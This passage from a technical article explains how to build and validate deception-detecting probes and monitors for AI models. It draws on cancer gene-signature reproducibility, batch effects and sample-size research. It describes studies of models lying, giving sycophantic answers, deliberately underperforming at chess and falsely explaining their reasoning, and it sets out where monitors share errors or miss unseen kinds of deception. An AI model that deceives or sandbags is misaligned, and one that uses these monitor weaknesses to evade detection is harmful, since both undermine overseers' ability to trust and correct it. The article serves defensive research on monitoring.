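The measure needs a probe trained on the target data, which requires labels for that data, and anyone who has those labels can measure the AUROC directly. It therefore explains why a probe transferred but can't predict whether the probe will transfer to an unlabelled kind of deception. Comparing two finished probes requires no labels, so a builder can track their correlation on live traffic.

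The sign of the correlation also matters. Probes trained on the expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so they tended to rank true and false statements the wrong way round. Reporting only the strength of the correlation would make such a probe look useful.

### Verdicts on individual cases

Detectors with matching scores can still classify the same input differently. Bajwa and Poesio point out that no single threshold suits both of their probe types, because logistic-regression scores centre on zero and difference-of-means scores do not. A threshold chosen on familiar data may not suit new data either.

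The plain measure of prediction concordance is the share of cases with the same verdict. It can be misleading when flags are rare. Two monitors that each flag a random 1% of transcripts agree on 98% of them, nearly always because neither raised a flag. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way that Kuncheva's index corrects list overlap:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

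The two random monitors have a kappa of 0. Kappa also falls when thresholds differ. If two monitors rank all transcripts identically but one flags the top 5% and the other the top 15%, they agree on 90% of cases, yet their kappa is only 0.46. Each detector's flag rate is therefore worth reporting alongside kappa.

In *Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer* (2006), Fan, Oh and colleagues applied five predictors to the same 295 breast tumours. Four of them separated patients with better survival from those with worse survival, but the fifth, a ratio of two genes, did not. The 70-gene signature and the recurrence score (the basis of the Oncotype DX test) share only one gene, yet they classified 239 patients (81%) the same way. Fan and colleagues concluded that gene overlap is a poor measure of reproducibility and that researchers should compare how predictors classify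 individual samples.

A decade later, *Comparing Breast Cancer Multiparameter Tests in the OPTIMA Prelim Trial* (Bartlett, Bayani and colleagues, 2016) reported less reassuring results from 302 tumours and five tests: Oncotype DX, MammaPrint (the commercial form of the 70-gene signature), Prosigna and two versions of a four-protein test called IHC4. Earlier studies had mostly re-created such tests from published data, and researchers had blamed the re-creation for much of the disagreement. This trial used the real tests, although the IHC4 versions ran on small tissue cores. The five tests agreed on whether a tumour was high risk in only 39.4% of cases. Kappa between pairs of tests ranged from 0.33 to 0.60, below the 0.8 that the trial's planners had assumed. The highest value was between the two versions of IHC4, which measure the same proteins by different techniques.

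The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Fan and colleagues' 81% is the agreement between two tests, while OPTIMA Prelim's 39.4% is the share of tumours on which all five tests agreed. Given how often each of Fan's two tests called a tumour high-risk, they would agree 53% of the time by chance, so 81% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.59, close to that of the best pair in OPTIMA Prelim. Missing data may also account for some of the remaining 60.6% in OPTIMA Prelim, since only 236 of the 302 tumours had results from every test.

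Agreement also depends on the mix of patients. Fan and colleagues included tumours without the oestrogen receptor, which almost always get a high-risk recurrence score. Without these easy cases, agreement fell from 81% to 77%. OPTIMA Prelim recruited only patients whose tumours had the receptor. A builder could similarly inflate the agreement between two deception detectors by filling the test set with plainly harmless conversations.

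*Incorporating clinicopathological and molecular risk prediction tools to improve outcomes*, a 2023 review, cautions that thresholds explain part of the disagreement. Oncotype DX rated 82.1% of the OPTIMA Prelim tumours below high risk, and MammaPrint rated 61.4% below it. Even if both tests had ranked the tumours identically, they would have disagreed on about a fifth of them. But thresholds cannot explain all of the disagreement. *Uncovering the roles of microRNAs/lncRNAs in characterising breast cancer subtypes and prognosis* (2021) compared methods on 19 datasets and split each cohort at the median score, so that every method called half the patients high-risk. Most methods separated groups with different survival, but they still agreed poorly on individual patients.

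OPTIMA Prelim had no data on patient outcomes, so it could not show which test was right when they disagreed. *Comparative survival analysis of multiparametric tests* (Bartlett, Bayani and colleagues, 2021) examined such disagreements in 3,284 patients, using re-created versions of three tests. Of the patients who were low-risk on the Oncotype version, 279 were high-risk on the Prosigna version. After ten years, 75% of these 279 were free of distant metastases, compared with 92% of those who were low-risk on both. Oncotype's low-risk result was therefore too optimistic for this group. But among patients who were low-risk on Prosigna, an intermediate Oncotype result made almost no difference (91.5% against 92.2%).

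A test can still be useful when competing tests would lead to different treatment for some patients. The main OPTIMA trial used Prosigna to decide who received chemotherapy. CancerNetwork (2026) reports that after five years, 90.3% of patients in the test-directed group were alive and free of invasive breast cancer, compared with 91.8% of those who had standard chemotherapy. The difference was within the trial's non-inferiority margin. For someone deciding whether to use Prosigna, this result matters more than any kappa measuring its agreement with other tests.

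### Agreement is not correctness

Signatures can agree on most patients and still predict poorly. Kim (2009) built signatures from random groups of breast cancer patients and applied them to the same test patients in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*. With enough training data, the signatures agreed on over 90% of patients, but the best average error rate was 34.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

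In such a case, the detectors must share most of their errors. Suppose two detectors judge the same 200 transcripts, agree on 190 and are each wrong on 70. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of the 10 transcripts where they disagree, which accounts for 10 of the 140 errors. The other 130 errors come from 65 transcripts that both detectors get wrong. A reviewer who examined only the disagreements would miss all 65.

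More generally, the two error rates add up to the rate at which the detectors disagree plus twice the rate at which both are wrong. If they disagree on 20% of transcripts, their error rates must total at least 20%. Detectors that always agree could still both be wrong on any share of transcripts.

Voting doesn't remove shared errors either. When Fan and colleagues combined three of their predictors by majority vote, the result was not noticeably better than any one of them. Deception probes trained on similar material can also share errors, as Ying and colleagues' probes did on sycophantic lies. Agreement between detectors is stronger evidence when their builders used different data and definitions of deception, but measuring how often the detectors are right still requires labelled cases.

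The table matches common claims about a detector to the figures that would support them.

| Claim | Measure to report | Details to give with it |
|---|---|---|
| These features are the important ones | Kuncheva's index, averaged over all pairs of runs, and a version that allows for similar features | List length, number of candidate features, and what changed between runs |
| Two directions are interchangeable for steering | Ordinary cosine, and the measured effect of steering with each | Layer, and the scaling of the activations |
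| Two probes rank transcripts alike | Correlation of their scores (the Mahalanobis cosine), with its sign | The dataset, since the value can change on another |
| Two detectors give the same verdicts | Share of matching verdicts, and kappa | Both thresholds, how often each detector raises a flag, and the share of easy cases |
| A detector works on a new kind of deception | AUROC on labelled examples of that kind | How the examples got their labels |
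| A detector's verdicts are correct | Rates of missed deception and false alarms at the chosen threshold | Errors shared with any detector used as a cross-check |

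## How many labelled examples are needed

Some measures of stability improve much faster than others as a dataset grows. After a few hundred examples, two detectors can classify nearly every case the same way while their feature lists still have little in common. The number of examples needed therefore depends on what the detector is for.

### A model of list overlap

*Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany, 2006) calculates how many patients two independent studies would need to produce similar gene lists. Its model compares how much the genes truly differ with how noisy the estimates are. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany, 2012) sets out much the same model for rankings in general.

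1. Take each gene's correlation r with outcome and transform it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). The order of the genes stays the same, but the error in z is now roughly normal, with variance 1/(n − 3) for a study of n patients, whatever the gene's true correlation.
2. Assume that the true values of z follow a normal distribution across genes, with mean 0 and variance V. The larger V is, the more clearly the best genes stand out.
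3. Two separate studies estimate the same gene as z + e₁ and z + e₂. The errors are independent, so across genes the two estimates have covariance V. Each has variance V + 1/(n − 3), and the correlation between them is ρ = V / (V + 1/(n − 3)).
4. Each study lists the genes whose estimates are furthest from zero. For the top 1.2% (70 genes out of 5,852), the cutoff is 2.51 standard deviations. The expected overlap is the chance that a gene beyond the cutoff in one study is also beyond it in the other. It depends only on ρ and the cutoff, and a computer can find it by numerical integration.

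Subtracting the noise variance, 1/(n − 3), from the variance of the estimated values gives an estimate of V, which cannot be observed directly. One breast cancer dataset gave V = 0.00445. The true values then have a standard deviation of 0.067, while the error with 100 patients has a standard deviation of 0.10, so most of the variation in such a study is noise. The table shows the model's results for this V. Its last column is for comparing one study's list with the true list, and it uses a correlation of √ρ because only one list is noisy.

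| Patients per study | Correlation of estimates (ρ) | Overlap of two studies' lists | Overlap with the true list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 4% | 13% |
| 300 | 0.57 | 14% | 29% |
| 600 | 0.73 | 26% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 37% | 52% |
| 2,300 | 0.91 | 54% | 67% |

An overlap of 50% requires V to be about 8.3 times the noise, so n ≈ 8.3/V. That is about 1,900 patients here and about 2,800 for a second breast cancer dataset with V = 0.0030. Ein-Dor and colleagues put the requirement at "several thousand". The last column is consistent with the results of Zuk and colleagues, who applied the model to six cancer datasets and found that overlap with the true list reached about 50% only at around 1,000 patients.

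The top of a ranking is much less stable than the ranking as a whole. With 100 patients, Zuk and colleagues' formula for normally distributed scores implies that about 68% of gene pairs would be in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Yet only 13% of the genes on the short list would belong there. Reporting a rank correlation over all features could therefore make an unstable short list look reliable.

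The model makes four assumptions: the errors are normal, they have the same variance for every gene, they are independent between genes, and the true values are normally distributed. The team checked these on its six datasets and found that they mostly held, with some departures in lung cancer. Correlated errors between genes should affect how much the overlap varies between pairs of studies more than they affect its average. The last assumption is the most likely to fail for SAE features. Many of them are almost never active, and a few may track the label far better than the rest, which would make the top few more stable than the model predicts.

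Resampling a single dataset can make a gene list look more stable than it is. For two separate studies of 77 patients each, the model predicts an overlap of about 3%, or two genes out of 70. The 2005 bootstrap experiment gave an overlap of 12.2 genes because it drew both lists from the same 96 patients, so a gene that did well by chance in that group tended to reach both. A builder who bootstraps one set of transcripts will similarly overestimate how well the feature list would hold up on a new set.

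### The prediction against 1,372 patients

Kim tested the prediction on eight breast cancer datasets measured with the same type of array. After centring each dataset on its own average to reduce batch effects, he pooled them into a set of 1,372 patients. He then drew random groups of patients, listed the 100 genes most strongly associated with survival in each group, and compared the lists. The average overlap was 1.33% with 100 patients per group and 16.56% with 600.

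These figures are lower than those in the table, partly because the lists were more selective. The arrays have about 22,000 probe sets, so a list of 100 is the top 0.45%. With that cutoff and the same V, the model predicts overlaps of about 2% and 21%. Two random groups of 600 from the 1,372 patients also have about 262 patients in common, which raises the overlap between their gene lists, so two separate cohorts of 600 would probably have agreed on even fewer genes. Kim's results therefore support the prediction that a stable list takes thousands of patients, and if anything suggest that the model overestimates the overlap.

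Classifiers agreed on individual patients with much less training data. Pairs of classifiers that Kim trained on different groups agreed on an average of 83.3% of the test patients when each had 100 training patients, 91.2% with 200 and 94.6% with 300. These classifiers used every gene that passed a significance test instead of a fixed 100, so the two sets of results do not describe exactly the same signatures. The shared patients inflate the agreement too. Even so, a few hundred patients were enough for classifiers to agree on most cases, while 600 were far too few for a stable gene list.

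The problem persists with RNA sequencing, which has largely replaced microarrays and counts RNA fragments instead of measuring the brightness of spots. Degen and Medo (2025), in *Replicability of bulk RNA-Seq differential expression and enrichment analysis results*, drew 18,000 small experiments from 18 real datasets and found that results from underpowered experiments are unlikely to replicate. A 2021 study, *High heterogeneity undermines generalization of differential expression results in RNA-Seq analysis*, found far lower reproducibility in small samples. It also reports that a large proportion of the genes detected in large samples were irreproducible, and attributes this to real differences between patients.

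### Good accuracy can take far fewer examples

A small dataset is often enough if the only goal is accurate prediction. In *Sample size planning for developing classifiers using high dimensional DNA microarray data*, Dobbin and Simon (2006) asked how many samples bring a classifier's expected accuracy within a chosen margin, such as five percentage points, of the best that any linear classifier could achieve. They used this benchmark rather than a fixed target such as 95% accuracy because no amount of data can fully separate two classes that overlap.

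In their model, some genes differ between two classes and the rest are noise. The number of samples needed depends mainly on the effect size, which is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. With one informative gene among thousands and an effect size of 1.5, about 60 samples are enough to come within five percentage points of the best possible accuracy. They conclude that 20 to 30 samples per class may be adequate in many cases, because when a good predictor exists, some genes usually differ enough between the classes to be easy to find.

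More samples may be needed when every gene is only weakly informative. If m independent genes each have an effect size of 0.2, the best possible accuracy is Φ(0.1√m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That limit is 76% for 50 genes and 92% for 200. But each gene is so hard to tell from noise that a classifier may need 500 samples or more to get near the limit. A detector that has to combine many weak signs of deception would have the same difficulty.

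These sample sizes guarantee only the average accuracy over many training sets. In one of Dobbin and Simon's simulations with small samples, classifiers averaged 92% but the worst scored 79%, and a builder with a single training set cannot tell whether their classifier is close to the average or the worst. The sizes also assume that the classes are equally common. For a rarer class, Dobbin and Simon suggest dividing the balanced sample size by twice that class's share of the population. If 1% of transcripts are deceptive, a balanced requirement of 60 becomes 60 ÷ 0.02 = 3,000 randomly collected transcripts, which still contain only about 30 deceptive ones. Collecting extra deceptive examples takes much less work, although the builder then needs a separate estimate of how common deception is.

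The difficulty of the task can matter more than the method. In *Effect of training-sample size and classification difficulty*, Popovici, Chen and colleagues (2010) tested 40 combinations of gene-selection method and classifier on three prediction tasks, using data from 230 breast cancers. The easiest task was predicting whether a tumour had the oestrogen receptor. Predicting whether chemotherapy would eliminate the tumour was harder, and it was hardest among tumours without the receptor, which resemble each other more.

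| Task | Genes or gene fragments clearly linked to the outcome | AUROC on 100 new patients, or the relevant subgroup | Effect of more training patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptor status | 1,502 | 0.88 to 0.94 | Levels off at 80 to 100 |
| Response to chemotherapy | 252 | 0.61 to 0.80 | Still improving at 220 |
| Response, receptor-negative only | 5 | 0.34 to 0.62 | Barely improves from 25 to 85 |

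The team fitted each learning curve with accuracy = a + b/n, where a is the level the curve approaches and b is negative if accuracy improves with more data. Researchers can use this fit to estimate from a pilot study how much a larger one would improve accuracy. The curve for the hardest task was flat, however, which could mean either that 85 patients were too few to show the trend or that gene expression contained little information about the outcome. A builder whose deception probe stops improving at a poor AUROC faces the same uncertainty. Training directly on the target data, as Natarajan and colleagues did, can help resolve it.

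### Counting scenarios instead of transcripts

All these formulas count independent examples. A cancer study gets one from each patient, but a deception dataset can contain many transcripts of nearly the same situation. According to Bajwa and Poesio, the AI Liar dataset has 54 transcripts from 27 scenarios, and the Roleplaying dataset has 742 from 371, with one honest and one deceptive version of each scenario.

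Matched pairs are useful because comparing the two transcripts cancels out whatever they share, but each pair is still only one independent comparison. An AUROC of 0.70 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.14 on a dataset the size of AI Liar and ±0.04 on one the size of Roleplaying, by a standard approximation that ignores the pairing. Differences of a few hundredths between probes on AI Liar are therefore hard to interpret.

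Survey statisticians have a formula for examples that come in groups:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)c)

If a dataset has N examples, with m from each scenario, it is equivalent to N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)c) independent examples, where c is the correlation between examples from the same scenario. If a builder writes 100 scenarios and paraphrases each one 50 times, and c is 0.5, the 5,000 transcripts are equivalent to 5,000 ÷ 25.5, or about 196, independent ones. With 500 paraphrases of each scenario, the 50,000 transcripts would be equivalent to only about 200. The same problem applies to tokens. A 200-token response gives a probe 200 rows of activations, but they all come from one situation and have one label.

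The right unit to count also depends on what the builder wants to claim. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built a jailbreak dataset of up to a million examples by placing harmful and harmless requests inside 261 wrappers (texts or encodings meant to get a model to comply). That is a very large sample for a claim about new requests in familiar wrappers, but a sample of 261 for a claim about new wrappers. Similarly, the 306 facts in the standard recipe supply only one example of the contrast between prompts, so builders need to plan for variety of prompts separately.

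When splitting the data into training and test sets, a builder should keep every version of a scenario in the same set. Otherwise the detector may do well on the test set because it was trained on the same situations in different words.

### Learning curves for probes

Wu and Wei have published the largest set of probe learning curves, covering 20 language models and 32 to a million labels. Their six tasks include judging whether statements are true and detecting sycophancy and harmful requests, but none involves strategic deception. They built new datasets because many public ones were unsuitable. On some, probes were nearly perfect after 32 labels, often because the words alone revealed the answer. Others had too few labels to show where the probe would stop improving. In the new datasets, examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that determine the label.

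They measure error as E = 1 − AUROC, which starts at 0.5 for guessing and falls towards a floor. For a model with N billion parameters and a probe trained on D labels, they fitted

E(N, D) = F + (0.5 − F) × B / (B + D√N)

F is the floor, which is lower for larger models, and B is a constant that depends on the task and the model family. The probe gets half of its possible improvement from D = B/√N labels, so larger models need fewer labels to reach this halfway point. In separate fits for each size of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, the halfway point on the truth task was 8,200 labels for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 240 for the 72-billion-parameter model.

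For the 7-billion-parameter version, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.58 with 300 labels and 0.86 with 10,000. These estimates are rough, because the formula's predictions differ from the measured errors by 0.03 on average and by up to 0.115. They also apply only to a large probe that reads every layer and has about 100,000 weights at this model size. A simple linear probe on the last token has 3,584 weights and needs fewer labels to get close to its own minimum error. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the simple probe outperformed the large one up to about 9,100 labels.

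Other work suggests that a few hundred examples can be enough. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations and tested them on separately built datasets. He counted a curve as level once doubling the data no longer added more than 0.01 to the AUROC. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, a model from Google, with prompts that described the test conversations to the generator, the results were:

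| What the probe detects | Examples for half the gain (median) | Examples until the curve levels off |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 22 | 110 to 170 |
| Harmful replies | 22 | 110 to 350 for three of four data generators |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 164 | 350 or more, with two of four still improving at 590 |

The medians cover all his fitted curves for that model, including those with less detailed prompts. He attributes most of the difference between the concepts to how much training a probe on one kind of conversation helps it on the others.

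Several differences could explain why Wu and Wei's probes needed so many more labels. Their paired examples remove most verbal clues, their main probe has far more weights, and many of their models are smaller. A builder should therefore not assume that the number of labels that worked in one study will work for another task or probe.

A probe can also have room to improve after its learning curve levels off. When Checkervarty's generators had only a general description of instruction-following, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.71 with 590 examples. The same type of probe reached 0.98 when trained on the test distributions. More data from the same source may do little to close such a gap.

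Real examples of deception may be scarcer than any of these studies assume. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on spam emails and on dishonest answers from MASK, using as few as one positive example. With 1 to 10 positives, using many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK) instead of one negative per positive raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit almost disappeared. The averages cover the five best probes in the range, which probably makes small samples look somewhat more reliable than they are.

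They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write extra spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but increasing it tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse. Some of the generated emails were very similar, and the probes seem to have learned GPT-4o-mini's style. The result fits the formula for grouped examples, in which each new variation on the same source adds less, but it also shows that too many variations can do harm.

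All three studies measure how well probes detect, so a builder who needs stable features or verdicts has to draw those curves separately:

1. Divide the scenarios at random into two halves with none in common, and set aside a third group for testing.
2. Draw 25 scenarios from each half, build a detector from each draw with the full procedure, including feature selection, and apply both to the test group.
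3. Record Kuncheva's index for the features, the correlation of the scores, kappa for the verdicts, and each detector's AUROC.
4. Repeat with 50, 100, 200 and so on up to the size of the halves, and repeat the whole process with new random divisions.
5. Plot each measure against the number of scenarios, and continue collecting until the one that the detector's use depends on is high enough.

The two halves must not share scenarios, because shared scenarios would inflate the agreement, as shared patients did in Kim's experiment. This means the curve stops at half the available data. Fitting a + b/n can extend it, but extrapolating this way is risky. List overlap may not follow that shape, since in Kim's data it rose in roughly a straight line up to 600 patients.

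For a list of SAE features, the 2006 model gives a quicker estimate. Suppose a pilot has 103 independent scenarios and the transformed correlations between features and labels have a variance of 0.020. Noise accounts for 1/(103 − 3) = 0.010 of that variance, which leaves V = 0.010. Two lists of the top 1.2% of features would then share half their entries if each list were built from about 8.3 ÷ 0.010 = 830 scenarios. This is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate because SAE features behave so unevenly.

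### Sizing the negative set

Testing a detector for false alarms usually takes many more labelled examples than training it. If a monitor checks a million transcripts a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones, reviewers get about 1,000 false alarms a day. If one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive and the monitor catches all 100, only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

Dobbin and Simon give the usual formula for the number of cases needed in a test set, n = 4z²p(1 − p)/L², where p is the expected accuracy, L is the width of the confidence interval, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the expected accuracy is 90%, an interval 12 percentage points wide requires about 100 cases. They warn that the formula is valid only if the test set is expected to contain at least five correct and five incorrect classifications. A good monitor may raise no false alarms on its test set, in which case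 the formula would give an interval of zero width.

The calculation for that case is simple. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent negatives is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Finding no false alarms in 500 negatives shows only that the rate is probably below 0.6%, which could still mean 6,000 false alarms a day in the example above. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 negatives with no false alarms. With one false alarm, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so showing the same 0.1% limit takes about 4,700 negatives. With two, it takes about 6,300. A builder who expects a few false alarms should plan for the larger numbers.

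By the same rule, a detector that caught all 27 deceptive transcripts in AI Liar could still miss about 10% of similar ones. Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because with 300 negatives the threshold depends on the three that score highest, and a different sample could move it considerably.

The negatives must also be independent and resemble the traffic the monitor will run on. If 3,000 honest transcripts come from 60 templates, and the detector tends to flag either all or none of the transcripts from a template, the effective sample size is close to 60. The upper bound on the false-positive rate is then about 5%, fifty times the rate the builder meant to rule out.

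## Collecting and labelling training data from several sources

Using more scenarios and datasets gives a builder more independent examples. But it also introduces differences between the sources that are unrelated to deception, and a detector can learn those instead.

### When the processing day predicts relapse

Cancer researchers call such a difference a batch effect. Leek, Scharpf and colleagues surveyed published studies and found many cases in which batch effects could lead to wrong biological conclusions (*Tackling the widespread and critical impact of batch effects in high-throughput data*, 2010).

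Suppose a laboratory measures 40 tumours, 20 from patients who relapsed and 20 from patients who did not. It processes all the relapse samples on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, and Monday's dye makes every reading 1 unit too high. A gene with a true level of 5 in every tumour then averages 6 in the relapse group and 5 in the other, so it seems to predict relapse. The readings would be the same if the dye were accurate and the gene really were 1 unit higher in relapsing tumours. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, even if the laboratory measures 4,000 tumours this way. Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues (2016) write in *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* that batch effects at their worst make a dataset useless.

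The best remedy is a balanced design. If the laboratory processes 10 relapse samples and 10 others each day, the gene averages 5.5 in both groups and the false difference disappears. *Exposome influences*, a review of Alzheimer's research, also recommends common protocols, random allocation and reference samples that laboratories measure in every batch.

Researchers who inherit unbalanced data have to correct it afterwards. One correction, mean-centring, subtracts each gene's average within a batch from that gene's readings in the batch. In the Monday and Tuesday example, this would give both groups an average of zero for every gene, removing real differences along with false ones.

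Partial imbalance does less harm. Suppose Monday has 15 relapse samples and 5 others, and Tuesday has the reverse. Without correction, the uninformative gene shows a false difference of 0.5 between the groups. Centring each day's samples removes it, but also shrinks a real difference of 1 to 0.75, because the daily averages it subtracts include part of that difference. Comparing patients only with others from the same day would recover the full difference.

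Kim mean-centred his eight breast cancer datasets before pooling them, then clustered the samples and found no distinct grouping by dataset. This check can miss subtler distortions. One of his datasets had 54 tumours, all oestrogen-receptor-positive, while another had 134 receptor-positive and 64 receptor-negative tumours. Centring sets the average receptor level to zero in both, so a typical receptor-positive tumour has a value near zero in the first dataset and above zero in the second.

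ComBat, which Johnson, Rabinovic and Li (2007) introduced in *Adjusting batch effects in microarray expression data using empirical Bayes methods*, adjusts the spread of each gene's readings as well as their average. Earlier methods often needed more than 25 samples per batch, because a gene's shift is hard to estimate from a few noisy readings. ComBat uses an empirical Bayes method, which pulls each gene's estimated shift towards the average shift of all genes in the batch:

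adjusted shift = (nτ² × gene's own shift + s² × average shift) / (nτ² + s²)

Here n is the number of samples in the batch, τ² is the variance of the true shifts across genes, and s² is the noise variance of a single reading. Suppose τ² is 0.1, s² is 1, the average shift is 1.0, and the shift estimated from one gene alone is 1.9. ComBat would use a shift of 1.3 for that gene with 5 samples and 1.75 with 50.

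ComBat cannot separate batch effects from outcome effects when batch and outcome coincide completely. Researchers can include the outcome in ComBat's model so that the correction preserves its effect, but they can't correct a new patient's sample in the same way because they don't know that patient's outcome.

### A result that depends on the other patients

Correction can also make one patient's result depend on who else is in the batch. Patil, Bachant-Winner and colleagues (2014) showed this in *Avoiding test set bias with rank-based prediction*, using PAM50, a 50-gene signature that assigns breast cancers to five subtypes. They rescaled each gene's measurements across 198 patients and classified everyone, then repeated the process on random groups of 2 to 120 of the same patients. Some patients changed subtype, especially in small groups, even though the raw measurements and the classification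 rule stayed the same.

The mix of patients also affected agreement with the original subtypes. In groups of 40, agreement was close to its highest when about 32% of the patients lacked the oestrogen receptor, as in the full set, and fell as the share moved away from that level.

PAM50 ranks a patient's 50 genes from least to most active and compares that order with the typical order in each subtype. Rescaling each gene across patients can change the patient's order. Without rescaling, the result depends only on the patient's own sample. Patil (2016) confirmed in *Assessing reproducibility and value in genomic signatures* that the subtypes then stayed the same in every group.

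In tests on tumour grade, overall accuracy was similar with and without rescaling, but the errors sometimes shifted from one grade to another. For one signature trained on Illumina arrays and tested on Affymetrix arrays, leaving out the rescaling lowered accuracy on grade 1 tumours from 87% to 79% and raised it on grade 3 tumours from 75% to 87%. Another solution is to normalise every new sample against a fixed reference set.

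A probe builder can make the same mistake when rescaling each activation to mean 0 and variance 1, the last step of the standard recipe. The means and standard deviations should come from the training data and stay fixed. Suppose honest transcripts average a score of 0 and deceptive ones 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the software centres each batch on its own mean, a half-deceptive test set puts the two groups at −2 and +2, and a threshold of 0 works well. In live traffic with 1% deception, the batch mean is 0.04, so honest transcripts centre on −0.04 and the same threshold flags almost half of them.

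AUROC would not reveal this fault, because changing the mean shifts all scores in a batch equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. Changing the standard deviations can also change the ranking, because it alters the relative weights of the activations.

### More framings or more facts

The nearest equivalents of the processing day in a deception dataset are the wording of the prompt, whether the prompt sets up a role-play, and whether the model wrote the response itself. Natarajan and colleagues provide the best evidence on wording. When they repeated their analysis of 2,000 probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the system prompts explained 71.0% of the variation in performance (70.6% on Gemma 2 9B), and the training facts explained 4.5% (2.5% on Gemma 2 9B).

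They wrote 57 pairs of prompts. Some pairs target a type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Others express the general contrast between honesty and deception, for instance by telling the model to "Always tell the truth" or "Always tell lies", or by describing it as an AI "designed to be fundamentally truthful" or "fundamentally deceptive".

A builder with a fixed budget should therefore add new framings before new facts. This recommendation is an inference. The experiment shows that the choice of framing matters, but each of its 2,000 probes used a single pair of prompts, so it did not test whether combining framings improves a probe.

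The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each ingredient. They tried only three layers, for example. Seven of their prompt pairs contrast behaviours that are not deceptive, such as joking, and if the 2,000 probes included those pairs, their poor results would increase the share that prompts explain. The researchers also measured each probe's performance on only 150 validation transcripts from three datasets.

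Prompts with different wording can still share a framing. Six of the prompts, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, produced probes whose scores correlated at about 0.85 on average. By the formula for grouped examples, six such framings are equivalent to about 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.85) ≈ 1.1 independent ones. Builders can check this correlation on a pilot dataset before paying for a full one.

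### Responses the model wrote and responses it was given

In the standard method, the detector's builder supplies the assistant's responses. Researchers call such data off-policy, and call it on-policy when the model writes the responses. A model may process its own lies differently from supplied sentences that it would never have written, and a deployed monitor reads only the model's own responses. The worst arrangement combines honest responses from the model with deceptive ones from another source, because a detector can then predict the label from who wrote the response.

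Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested whether model-written lies would produce detectors that transfer better. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including pressure to contradict a known fact, deliberate underperformance at chess, and false explanations of how the model had reached an answer. They fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to answer whether they had lied, rather than training probes.

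AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training. On other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Model-written responses were therefore not enough to make these detectors transfer. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because the 12 settings differ from earlier datasets in other ways. Probes may also behave differently from fine-tuned models.

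Detectors seemed to transfer to tasks that superficially resembled their training data. A detector trained on false denials of ability in one task also worked on deliberate chess mistakes, which involve a similar pretence, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

### What joint training can recover

Ying and colleagues seem to have reached a more hopeful result than Hopkins and colleagues, who found that combining datasets did not improve detection of new types of lie. Ying and colleagues' probes scored above 0.95 within a domain. Training on all the domains together restored good performance even on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, where probes trained on ordinary truths had scored about 0.55.

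The results are compatible because Ying and colleagues' joint training set included examples from every domain in the test, while Hopkins and colleagues held out half of the lie types. A single linear probe can evidently cover several known kinds of deception, but the joint-training result doesn't show that it would catch a kind missing from its training data. Builders should therefore include every kind they need to detect in the training data. They may also be able to improve transfer by restricting the probe to selected directions, or they could choose a separate probe for each kind.

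Who wrote the text doesn't by itself explain the failure on sycophancy. The model wrote the sycophantic answers, whereas it was given the statements in Ying and colleagues' five truth domains. But probes trained on those statements still did well on most of the earlier tests that used model-written lies.

Their sycophancy data are also an example of a balanced design for deception. Both transcripts in a pair have the same question and the same invented expert, and the model agrees with the expert in both, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement. In the honest transcript, the expert favours the answer that the model gave when asked neutrally. In the deceptive one, the expert favours a different answer and the model switches to it.

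Changing the model can have a similar effect to changing the laboratory, so pooling activations from two versions of a model means pooling two batches. In one comparison, probes trained on truth domains scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 after the model was trained to be a chat assistant.

The expectation-inverted set counts true statements as lies. If a probe trained on it had learned only to treat true statements as deceptive, its AUROC on ordinary truths should have been near 0.05 (1 minus 0.95), but it was about 0.28. The probe probably learned a mixture of truth and something related to the instruction to act dishonestly. Pooling this set with ordinary true and false statements labels some true statements deceptive and others honest, and the builder needs a clear definition of deception to decide whether that is right.

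### Labels that depend on belief and intent

Deception is harder to label than a metastasis, which a doctor can see on a scan, because a grader can't see what a model believes or intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label by this definition, for three reasons.

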